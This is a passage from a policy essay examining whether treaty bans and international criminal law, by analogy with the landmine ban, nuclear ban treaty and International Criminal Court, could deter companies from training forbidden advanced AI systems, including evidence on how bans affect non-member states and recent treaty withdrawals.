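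*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy 2024) reviews later studies and finds mixed results. In Kenya, joining the court made little difference to violence by state agents, but killings fell after the court opened an investigation. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, atrocities rose around the time of one rebel leader's conviction and fell around the time another surrendered. One study found that in African civil wars the court deterred only rebels, nearly the reverse of Jo and Simmons's result. Another found that the court's interventions may have made sexual violence by government forces worse. Dancy's own analysis links more and longer sentences from international courts to less atrocity in the convicted people's countries. He thinks sentences work mostly by expressing a norm and only sometimes by frightening people.

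The court probably restrains some governments some of the time, but nobody can reliably measure how much. Jo and Simmons offer a plausible explanation of how a court with few arrests could still have an effect. Ratification was associated with a larger fall in killing in countries that received more foreign aid and in those where human rights groups were growing, which suggests that leaders feared losing money and support as well as going to prison.

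By that reasoning, the head of an AI company should be easier to deter than a warlord. Executives travel and need investors and recruits, and an arrest warrant would interfere with all of these. But almost everyone thought massacring civilians was evil before the court existed. Developers who believe they are curing diseases, or keeping a dangerous technology out of worse hands, may feel little shame about breaking a rule they consider mistaken.

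### Would building a forbidden AI be a crime?

Existing law already covers much deliberate misuse. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, gives the example of an engineer who designs a social media algorithm to spread incitement against an ethnic minority, knowing that persecution will follow. The engineer could be criminally responsible even though the software selected which posts to promote. Coco argues that an AI system is an instrument, so the law should focus on the human who used it.

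A company that secretly trained a model above a treaty's limit would not have attacked anyone, and its conduct would fit none of the Rome Statute's four crimes. Even the weapons clauses in Article 8 cover only the use of weapons, so designing or storing one is not in itself a war crime. To prosecute such training, the statute's member states would have to add a new crime and decide what a defendant must have known or intended.

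Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires a defendant to mean to cause the result, or to know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have generally required something close to certainty. A laboratory head who believes there is a one in ten chance that a new system will escape control and kill a great many people, and trains it anyway, is reckless, which is usually not enough for liability. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, which would cover a doomsday cult but still not an overconfident company that took such a risk without intending the harm.

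Some scholars propose filling the gap with strict liability, under which a prosecutor need not prove a guilty state of mind. Coco discusses a proposal by Christine Carpenter to apply it to "ultrahazardous" attacks that use AI. *Constructing Electronic Liability for International Crimes* argues that without a rule of this kind, the court may be unable to deal meaningfully with crimes by autonomous systems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recommends strict liability offences for developers whose systems create systemic risks. Such offences would cover reckless executives, but also careful ones whose precautions failed. Governments that insisted on narrow definitions for genocide are unlikely to accept international prison sentences without proof of fault.

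A simpler solution is to make the forbidden act itself the crime. Under the limits in the draft treaties, it could be a crime to train a model with more than 10^24 operations without authorisation. Nobody performs that many operations by accident, so intent would be fairly easy to prove. In *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon draws a comparison with drunk driving. Lawmakers use evidence on crashes to set a blood alcohol limit, and a driver who exceeds it is guilty even if they get home safely.

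The comparison also shows why a criminal court would struggle with compute limits. Alcohol affects drivers in much the same way from year to year, but a technical body would have to keep lowering a compute limit as training methods improved, and defendants are entitled to know the law before they act. The court also exists for "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community", and judges can reject a case that is not grave enough. It would be hard to treat exceeding a compute limit as comparable to genocide, at least before serious harm had occurred.

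### Ecocide and harm that has not happened yet

The campaign to make severe environmental destruction, or ecocide, an international crime is the closest current attempt to extend the statute in this way. The Swedish prime minister Olof Palme used the word at a UN conference in 1972. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* points out that the statute directly covers environmental damage only when it is caused by an attack in a war between states. The court usually cannot act when a mining company poisons a region in peacetime.

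In 2021 a panel of lawyers proposed a definition of ecocide (Mackintosh, 2021, *200 Words to Save the Planet*). A person would commit ecocide through "unlawful or wanton acts", knowing that they were substantially likely to cause severe damage to the environment that was also widespread or long-term. "Wanton" means with reckless disregard for damage that would clearly be excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Inquirer's *Prosecuting ecocide* explains that the panel included this word because national laws permit many harmful projects, some of which, such as housing and transport, people badly need.

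This wording would solve two of the problems with an AI crime. The defendant need only know that severe damage is substantially likely, not certain. A prosecutor also would not have to wait for the damage, because the crime is acting despite the risk. Replacing "damage to the environment" with "loss of human control over an AI system" would give a fairly usable first draft.

The test of benefits would then be hard to apply. A developer could promise cures for cancer and enormous economic growth, and judges would have to decide whether a disputed chance of catastrophe was clearly excessive by comparison. Because no expert has observed a superintelligence, prosecutors would lack the kind of evidence available in environmental cases, where scientists can testify about the measured effects of cyanide in a river.

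McKinnon had already proposed a broader crime, "postericide", which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. It would cover creating a mechanism that could lead to extinction, or making an existing one worse, even if nobody had yet died. The possible dangers she names include AI, nuclear war, climate change and synthetic biology.

McKinnon's test for when a danger counts may exclude AI, however. Borrowing from the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that we can set aside exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, prevention is not excessively costly, and we understand the mechanism well and can see the conditions for it accumulating. Climate change meets that test, but McKinnon places AI among the technological dangers for which we have much less evidence or reliable theory, and a prosecutor would have to prove the mechanism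 beyond reasonable doubt.

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the statute in September 2024, 52 years after Palme's speech. A working group of the Assembly of States Parties, the body of the court's members, examines such proposals. If the members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of them, currently 84 of 125, must vote in favour. Campaigners have sometimes succeeded sooner in national law. Belgium's parliament, for example, voted in 2024 to make ecocide a national crime.

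### Company executives and the limits of the court's reach

The court can try only human beings. France proposed in Rome that the court also try companies, but the negotiators did not agree. Executives could still be tried as individuals. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, who was then hanged, because his firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz and he knew the camp was using it to kill people.

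Tesch's judges could point to people the gas had killed and to one man who ran the firm. Hundreds of researchers, several executives, a board and a cloud computing company may all contribute to an AI model. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands". To convict people as joint perpetrators, the International Criminal Court requires that each made an essential contribution to a common plan. The obvious defendant would be the person who approved the training run, and if a treaty required authorisation for large runs, there should be a record of who failed to ask for it.

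Location is a larger obstacle than job titles. Suppose an American company trains a forbidden model in California. The United States is not a member of the court, so neither the defendants' nationality nor the place of the act would give the court jurisdiction. In 2018 the court's judges decided that it was enough for part of a crime to happen in a member state, which let the prosecutor investigate the expulsion of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, into Bangladesh, a member. The same reasoning might apply if a model trained in California harmed people in Kenya, a member. But it would not apply if the crime were simply training the model, because no part of that crime would have happened in Kenya.

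A ban's supporters must therefore choose between a crime that requires harm and a crime of building the system. The first could reach developers in non-member countries, but only once the harm had begun. The second would allow earlier prosecution, but the court would seldom have jurisdiction in the countries where the leading developers work. Even a data centre in a member state might not help, since the members' 2010 understanding would shield Americans from a newly added crime. Members could abandon that understanding, because Article 121(5) itself mentions only members. But if Germany had not accepted the amendment, a German executive could then escape the charge while an American in the same building could face it. The United States already has sanctions on the whole court over its jurisdiction, and would be very unlikely to accept that.

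### Proposals so far

Very few proposals for an international crime of developing dangerous AI have been published. McKinnon's proposal and the omnicide proposal treat AI as one danger among several. Pearce comes closest to a plan for enforcing an AI moratorium, but he thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. He would rather borrow parts of the court's design, such as leaving cases to national authorities that are doing their job, and imposing detailed duties on members to help with evidence and arrests. The penalties would be more like those in the European Union's AI Act, under which a company that uses a prohibited system can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. He wants to stop companies from doing forbidden work in one country and profiting from it in another.

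*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes legal action against states instead. It argues that governments' existing human rights obligations require them to take precautions against catastrophic AI and to cooperate with each other, and that people could bring cases before human rights courts, as climate campaigners have done. This would not require a new crime. But such a court can rule only against governments that accept its authority, and even a successful case would not put any developer on trial.

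National criminal law looks more promising than either. In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares these sentences with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business. An American court could enforce such a law against the most important companies, with ordinary police and no dispute about jurisdiction, but Congress would have to pass it first.

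A coalition without the United States could pass similar laws at home and agree to prosecute or extradite any suspect who visited. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture already works this way, and British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998 partly on that basis. An executive who broke the AI ban in California would then have to avoid Paris and Tokyo. That would inconvenience someone with customers there, but it would probably not stop a company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history.

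## Effects on states that never joined

The threat of arrest is only one way a treaty might influence a country that refuses to join. Supporters of the mine ban and the nuclear ban also count on stigma, lost trade, wary investors, reluctant allies and pressure from voters. The best evidence comes from landmines, because campaigners have been tracking the behavior of countries outside the treaty since the 1990s.

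### How a ban could influence outsiders

Stigma may deter a government from laying mines because it would have to explain itself to allies and journalists, but a government can also lay them and deny it. Georgia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and according to Landmine Monitor (2009), its forces appear to have laid mines in most years from 2001 to 2006 while its government denied it.

A ban also shrinks the market, because members can no longer buy or sell the weapon. A producer outside the treaty loses most of its possible customers and some of its suppliers. Before the mine treaty existed, campaigners asked 47 American companies that had made parts for mines to give up the work, and 17 agreed, including Motorola.

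Investors can refuse to own shares in companies that make banned weapons. Norway's state oil fund excluded Singapore Technologies in 2002 because one of its subsidiaries made antipersonnel mines. In 2015 a company in the same group, Singapore Technologies Engineering, said that it no longer designed, produced or sold them, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The company left the business even though Singapore has never joined the mine ban treaty. But its statement came thirteen years after the exclusion, and it may have had other reasons for leaving.

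Allies that join a ban can also make a weapon awkward to use. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to help anyone do what it prohibits, which caused problems for American bases abroad. The United States removed its antipersonnel mines from Italy, Norway and Spain, but Germany and Japan decided that American mines on their territory were outside their jurisdiction and let them stay. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions expressly allows members to join military operations with countries that might use the weapon, which avoided much of this argument.

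Finally, a ban gives legislators and campaigners in an outside country a standard to hold their government to. Domestic pressure can also come before a treaty. Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the American ban on exporting antipersonnel mines, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The export ban took effect in October 1992, five years before the mine ban treaty.

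### Landmines outside the treaty

The number of governments using antipersonnel mines fell steeply in the treaty's first decade. Landmine Monitor counted 15 probable users in its 1999 edition, 14 in 2002, nine in 2003, four in 2004 and two in 2009. The next year it found only one government laying mines (Landmine Monitor, 2010). Rebel groups cannot join the treaty, but by 2009 at least 59 had promised to stop using mines.

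Some of that fall had little to do with outsiders' restraint. Angola, which admitted using mines until 2002, had signed the treaty and later became a full member. Several wars also ended. Ethiopia and Eritrea laid mines extensively in their border war of 1998 to 2000, and India and Pakistan did the same during a military standoff that ended in mid-2002. Both pairs might have stopped without any treaty.

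The number of governments using mines has since risen again. Human Rights Watch lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as the non-members that used mines in the period covered by the 2026 edition, along with Ukraine, which is still a member. The number also doesn't reflect how heavily each government uses them. Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes the contamination there to the most widespread use in decades.

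Production followed a similar path. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. By 2010 only 12 still made them or reserved the right to, and as few as three were actively manufacturing. The 2026 edition lists 15 such countries outside the treaty, and India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively manufacturing. Poland is on the list because it has left the treaty. Some of the others are replacing old designs with new ones. India's army received the first of 700,000 new mines at the end of 2021, and a South Korean company is developing artillery shells that scatter mines, with mass production planned for 2030.

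The change in trade lasted longest. Nine non-members, including China, India, Russia and the United States, formally suspended exports. From 1999, the monitor's researchers did not conclusively document any transfers between governments until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Illicit trade continued on a small scale. Iran, for example, says it stopped exporting in 1997, but deminers in Afghanistan later found Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000, and Iran's defence ministry was still advertising two types for export in August 2025.

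Trade changed more than use or production because a government that stops exporting mines can keep its own, and it has few customers to lose once most of the world has joined the treaty. The American export ban helped set the pattern before there was a treaty, so the wider campaign against mines probably contributed more to this change than the legal text did.

The campaign estimated that non-members held about 160 million antipersonnel mines in 1999 and may hold fewer than 50 million now. At least 105 million of this apparent fall of 110 million comes from a revised figure for China. The campaign used to attribute 110 million mines to China, which said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed a great many mines, or the first estimate may have been far too high.

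Votes at the United Nations show a milder shift. The General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions. In 2024 it passed by 173 to one, with 14 abstentions and Russia opposed. China has supported the resolution since 2005. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after repeatedly voting for the resolution, so a vote can be a step towards membership. It can also be a gesture that commits a state to little. Singapore, for example, votes in favour while arguing that a blanket ban on antipersonnel mines "may be counterproductive".

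### American policy and American practice

The United States has changed its landmine policy with almost every president.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | A ban on exporting antipersonnel mines takes effect |
| 1997–98 | Clinton declines to sign the treaty, then sets a goal of joining in 2006 |
| 2004 | George W. Bush drops that goal |
| 2014 | Obama rules out new production and limits use to the Korean Peninsula |
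| 2020 | Trump cancels Obama's limits |
| 2022 | Biden restores most of them and sets a goal of eventually joining |
| 2024 | Biden sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifts the geographic limits |

American practice was much steadier. When Obama announced his policy, Just Security noted that the United States had not produced antipersonnel mines since 1997. Leahy said the production ban only made official what had been "informal fact for a decade and a half". According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), after the treaty was made and before the latest reversal, American forces used the mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The restraint lasted through the Bush years and Trump's first term, although neither president wanted to join.

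This is probably the best evidence that a ban can restrain a great power that hasn't joined it. But the wars of those years were mostly against insurgents, and American troops who had to keep moving had little use for defensive minefields. The United States also kept an active stockpile of just over three million mines. When Trump cancelled Obama's limits in 2020, the White House said the limits could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict.

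Ukraine was a harder test, because its soldiers were defending a long front against infantry assaults. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that American officials argued mines would help slow the Russians down. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern about the transfers. The Stimson Center reports that the administration approved a second shipment twelve days after the first. Stigma led to much criticism but did not stop the deliveries, even though the president had said he wanted the United States to join the treaty one day.

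Hegseth went further on 2 December 2025. In a memo from the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he called mines a "force multiplier" that would let American troops hold ground with fewer people. He removed all geographic limits on their use, let the heads of regional and other major commands authorise it themselves, and ordered the services to destroy only mines that were unsafe or did not work. The policy was interim, and he asked for a permanent one within 90 days.

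He kept one important restriction, which allows American forces to use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them if that fails. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids these mines too, and ordnance experts quoted by the Daily Herald warn that they often fail. But the restriction responds to the campaigners' main complaint, that mines go on killing long after a war.

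In March 2026, images appeared online of what looked like American anti-vehicle mines in villages near Shiraz in southern Iran. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, though CBS could not verify the images. The Mine Ban Treaty generally allows anti-vehicle mines, but the American system that scatters this type can also release antipersonnel mines. In *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether it had done so. The 2026 edition of the campaign's monitor lists the United States only as "possibly" having used mines, The National reports.

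### The norm or the weapon?

The fullest case that these treaties influence non-members is the political scientist Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a book on the mine ban and the International Criminal Court. He argues that a treaty's members can establish a new standard of behaviour without the great powers' help, and that the great powers then find it hard to ignore. His evidence includes what governments do and how they justify it. In an earlier thesis on the same two treaties, *Norm development without the great powers*, he concludes that a strict treaty with gaps in its membership can do more for a norm than a weak one that the great powers accept.

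According to E-International Relations' review of *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower finds that several outsiders have adapted only partially, and that some try to avoid the ban by relying on other legal agreements with narrower rules. Hegseth's memo closely fits this description. It builds American policy around the self-destruction rules in the CCW's landmine protocol, which the United States accepts.

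An alternative explanation is that armies had lost interest in the weapon. Patrick Blagden's study for the Red Cross had already found that antipersonnel mines hardly affected the outcome of wars, and armies have since acquired drones and more accurate artillery. If mines were nearly useless, governments could take credit for giving them up on principle while losing little militarily.

Military value explains much of when governments used mines and when they refrained. Governments laid large numbers of mines when they faced an army across a fairly static line, as India and Pakistan did in 2001 and Russia and Ukraine do now. Most of the restraint came in years when few countries were in that situation. Bower published his book in 2017, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the hardest test of his argument.

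But usefulness alone cannot explain why countries that thought they needed mines stopped selling them, why Georgia denied using them, or why the United States gave up mines without a self-destruct mechanism. It also doesn't fully explain the recent return to mines. Latvia and Estonia both left the treaty, even though Latvia's military commander had said in January 2024 that his country had "far more efficient" weapons, and Estonia's had said in December that his forces did not need to leave the treaty to defend the country.

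The record fits a modest version of Bower's argument. The norm gave governments another reason not to use mines, which was enough to change their decisions when they thought mines were only marginally useful. It had much less effect when a government believed its country's survival was at stake.

The great powers were similarly selective about the International Criminal Court. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use any necessary means to free Americans held by the court. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer Sudan to the court by abstaining, and in 2011 the United States, Russia and China all voted to refer Libya. By then they accepted the court as a place to try other countries' leaders. Both referrals also shielded citizens of other non-member states from the court if they were taking part in authorised operations there.

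### Investors and voters in countries outside the nuclear ban

Campaigners for the nuclear ban also press banks and funds to stop financing the companies that make the weapons, and have had some success even in countries that oppose the ban. The large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, six months after the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty. ABP said that changes in society, including internationally, had made these investments unsuitable.

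The Dutch peace group PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) track the companies' financial backers. They found 306 banks, funds and insurers with substantial investments in 2022 and 260 in a report published in early 2025. But those 260 held more than $500 billion in shares and bonds, more than investors had held a year earlier.

Selling existing shares has a limited effect because somebody else buys them. Governments also pay for nuclear weapons through long contracts, so a manufacturer can be confident of its income even if pension funds divest. Divestment may still make the work less respectable, but there is no sign that it has stopped a government from getting a missile it wanted.

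Surveys suggest that many voters would welcome the ban. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, reports a survey of 1,333 people in Japan. About 75 per cent wanted their country to join, 17.7 per cent were opposed and the rest were undecided. The researchers also showed some respondents arguments against the treaty or told them about opposition to it, and concluded that the government could not use such messages to turn the public against the ban.

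Americans were easier to persuade. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), the same three researchers ran an experiment with 1,219 people in the United States. Policy arguments against the ban reduced support for it, and so did messages that only indicated how other people felt about it. The ban therefore can't rely much on American public opinion, since a government that campaigned against it could probably win over some of its supporters.

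Even firm public support for joining a ban may achieve little, as in Japan. In 2023 its government would not even send an observer to the members' meeting, according to Japan Today's *Nuclear arms ban treaty confab warns of 'existential threat to humanity'*. Voters can sincerely tell a researcher that Japan should join and then choose candidates based on taxes or pensions.

### The first review of the nuclear ban

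The members of the nuclear ban treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review its first years. According to WPXI, 46 other countries came as observers alongside the treaty's 75 members and 26 signatories, so roughly three quarters of the UN's members attended. None of the nine nuclear-armed states did.

The members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by the world's more than 2,000 nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer help. They put off creating an international trust fund for victims and for cleaning up test sites, but promised to keep working towards one. They also rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other country to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*.

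ICAN's head, Melissa Parke, said that the conference had already influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims that same week. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and people in French Polynesia had campaigned for years, and either government might have acted anyway. Governments can also compensate people for past tests far more easily than they can cut their arsenals.

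There is no comparable sign of influence on the weapons themselves. The nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News (2026). UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the president of the General Assembly told the conference he expected the world total to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

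States that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection have shown more interest in the ban than the nuclear powers have. Belgium, Germany and Norway all sent observers to the members' 2023 meeting. A draft of the meeting's declaration opposed hosting another country's nuclear bombs, which Belgium and Germany both do, but the members replaced that explicit reference with regret about "extended nuclear security guarantees". They may have softened the wording to keep the observers comfortable, in which case the members and the observers influenced each other.

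### Does the ban damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Opponents' most serious charge is that the ban weakens the NPT, which has done more than any other agreement to limit the number of nuclear-armed states. Perkovich explains how this could happen. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot force anyone to disarm, but they can refuse to support stricter inspections and other measures that the nuclear powers want.

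The NPT is in difficulty. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks, its members failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Delegates had already weakened the text repeatedly. Geo News reports that by the last day they had removed a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a reference to Iran's failure to meet its obligations.

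Yet little of this suggests that the ban caused the failures. The 2015 conference failed two years before the ban existed, mainly over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied. The exact reason for the 2026 failure was not clear at the time, but delegates were still arguing on the final day about the wording on Iran.

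Supporters say the ban and the NPT complement each other, and countries at the ban's review conference repeated this, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, for example, has worked for both treaties. He presided over the NPT talks in May and argued at the ban's conference in November for more countries to join the ban.

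Perkovich's own account of the ban's origins also weakens the charge, since non-nuclear states would have resented the nuclear powers' broken promises even without a new treaty. It is harder to rule out slower damage, in which countries put effort into the ban that they might have put into strengthening inspections. But the NPT's problems look more like a cause of the ban than a result of it.

### What studies of other treaties have found

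The broadest evidence is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to the environment, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Outside those fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature found that might make a treaty more effective.

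The mine ban and the nuclear ban have almost no enforcement, which seems to count heavily against them. However, Hoffman and colleagues also found that the treaties that worked seemed to work more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes. Supporters of humanitarian disarmament have made a similar argument since the 1990s.

The review is also limited because the researchers could not assign enforcement at random, and governments may accept strong enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. A bigger problem here is that many studies measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. If a ban changed the behaviour of both equally, that comparison would show no effect, so the method could miss the influence on outsiders that Bower describes.

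### Which of these pressures could affect AI developers?

Stigma worked well on Motorola because mine parts were a tiny share of its business and it had a brand to protect. A company whose whole plan is to build superintelligence would find it much harder to stop. Stigma may have more effect on its staff, since experienced researchers are scarce and can easily find other work. If many of them came to see training beyond a treaty's limit as shameful, a laboratory could struggle to find people to do it. But many researchers already believe the work is dangerous and continue because they think someone worse would otherwise do it, and a treaty without the United States and China would not remove that reason.

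Trade offers more leverage over AI than it did over landmines. India and South Korea can make mines for their own armies without exporting any, whereas leading AI developers depend on foreign chip factories and equipment and want customers worldwide. A coalition that included key chip and equipment suppliers could seriously harm those developers, and some draft treaties include trade penalties. But the American government would probably retaliate on behalf of its companies, which would still have a very large market at home.

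Investors might matter more too. A missile maker is supported by government contracts, but AI developers need enormous sums for data centres well before they know whether the spending will pay off. Refusing them new money would therefore hurt them much more than selling old shares. But the coalition would need most large investors to take part, and much of the money comes from American technology companies that would ignore a foreign treaty.

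Allies could refuse to host prohibited AI training, as Norway refused to keep American mines. That would close some sites to developers and perhaps slow them down, but developers could still build at home. Allies could also refuse to use a prohibited system in joint military operations. This would be difficult if the American armed forces came to rely on one for planning or intelligence, and allies might look for a loophole like the one Germany and Japan found for the mines on American bases.

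Pressure inside the United States could have the most effect, because Congress can bind American companies directly. Leahy's ban on mine exports lasted 32 years before a president sent mines abroad, and it did not depend on the United States joining a treaty. Doing the same for AI would still require a willing senator, though foreign campaigners could supply evidence, allies and a model text.

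## Withdrawal and retaliation since 2025

A ban treaty is unlikely to influence outsiders if its own members leave. Since 2025 five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they want the option of using mines against Russia. The International Criminal Court is losing members too, but it faces a greater danger from the United States, which never joined and is trying to dismantle it with sanctions.

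### The terms for leaving

All three treaties let a member leave, on different terms.

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons the state must give | If the state is at war when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, Article 20 | Six months | A full explanation | It stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Rome Statute, Article 127 | One year | None | It can still leave |
| Nuclear ban, Article 17 | Twelve months | The extraordinary events that have jeopardised its "supreme interests" | It stays bound until it is no longer in a conflict |

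The two weapons treaties were written to stop governments from dropping the rules in the middle of a war. A state that withdraws must give its reasons, but nobody has the power to reject them, so the requirement may embarrass a government but cannot keep it in the treaty. The Rome Statute protects the International Criminal Court even after a state leaves. The state must still cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member, and its citizens can still face trial for crimes from that time.

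### Five exits from the mine ban

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. The United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its defence of NATO allies. Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan to leave the ban in April.

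All five governments gave formal notice of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August 2025. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and Finland's and Poland's in early 2026. Abramson describes this as the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Lithuania had already left a second treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. It withdrew on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

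The departing states have a serious case. Finland shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and joined the mine ban only in 2012, when relations with Russia were much calmer. Finland had destroyed its million mines by 2015, and Poland more than a million by 2016. Russia accepted no such limits and has since mined large parts of Ukraine. A small army that must hold out until its allies arrive may value anything that slows an attack. Clinton made much the same argument about Korea.

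Campaigners reply that these countries would be laying the mines on their own land. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) points out that Finnish and Polish authorities still get requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War. A group of 101 Nobel laureates, including former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against leaving the treaty. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, asked how Latvia could keep its promise to protect civilians while reintroducing a weapon that harms them and soldiers alike.

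The military need is debatable, since Latvia's and Estonia's commanders had played it down, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. But whether or not the five governments were right, their exits expose a weakness in the treaty. Its rules matter most in wartime, so if members can leave once they think a war is likely, it mainly restrains countries that do not expect to fight one.

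The five countries that left also faced very few consequences. The remaining members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting in December 2025, but New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Abramson reported early in 2026 that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines, and Poland now appears to be doing so. Latvia has also said that it intends to develop or acquire them, according to Human Rights Watch.

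Membership has fallen by only two, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined over the same period. But the states that left include Finland and Poland, which have both manufactured mines before, while the Marshall Islands has no army.

### Ukraine's suspension

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 proposing that Ukraine leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty bars members from leaving during a conflict, so the exit would not have taken effect until the war with Russia ended. The government chose to suspend the treaty instead, citing Russia's extensive use of mines.

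The treaty has no provision for suspension. The other members rejected Ukraine's action at their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and asked it to keep working with them. Ukraine also has little basis for suspension in general treaty law. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to suspend a treaty only if the parties had not foreseen the change. The drafters of the mine ban foresaw that a member might be at war, because they wrote a rule for that situation.

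Ukraine has meanwhile used newly assembled mines, including types that drones can drop, according to Human Rights Watch.

The bar on wartime exits prevented Ukraine from lawfully leaving after Russia invaded it, while five countries at peace could leave because they feared an invasion. This gives governments a reason to leave before a war starts. The bar did not stop Ukraine from using mines, but it preserved Ukraine's legal duties to clear its land and destroy its stocks, and nobody will have to persuade a post-war parliament to ratify the treaty again.

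### What the casualty figure shows

The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The five exits came too late to explain that total, since the first ones took effect in the last week of December 2025 and the last in 2026.

The total also includes people hurt by unexploded bombs and shells, as the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) explains. Half of the casualties were in two countries that have never joined the treaty. Myanmar had 1,891, mostly because its army and the groups fighting it both use mines widely. Syria had 1,602, over 50 per cent more than the year before, because people returning home after the fall of the Assad government found explosives left by the war.

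A rise in the total can therefore reflect new mines, old ones, or people moving back to dangerous land. The figure is good evidence that these weapons keep hurting people after the fighting stops, and at least 5,078 of the casualties were civilians. It is much weaker evidence of whether the treaty works, because nobody can count the people who would have been hurt without it. Of the 54 countries and areas with casualties, 39 belong to the treaty, but that doesn't help in judging its effect either, since countries with mined land had more reason to join.

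### Why members are leaving the court

Seven countries are leaving the International Criminal Court, but not to recover a weapon. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger called the court a tool of "neocolonial repression". They can point out that all 15 people it had convicted were African, according to The Week's *The war on the ICC*. But most of the African countries that the court first investigated had asked it to get involved. The legal scholar Mel O'Brien, quoted in The Times of Israel's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, says that the three countries' rulers want to avoid accountability for harming their own people. The governments' criticism of the court and O'Brien's criticism of the governments may well both be justified.

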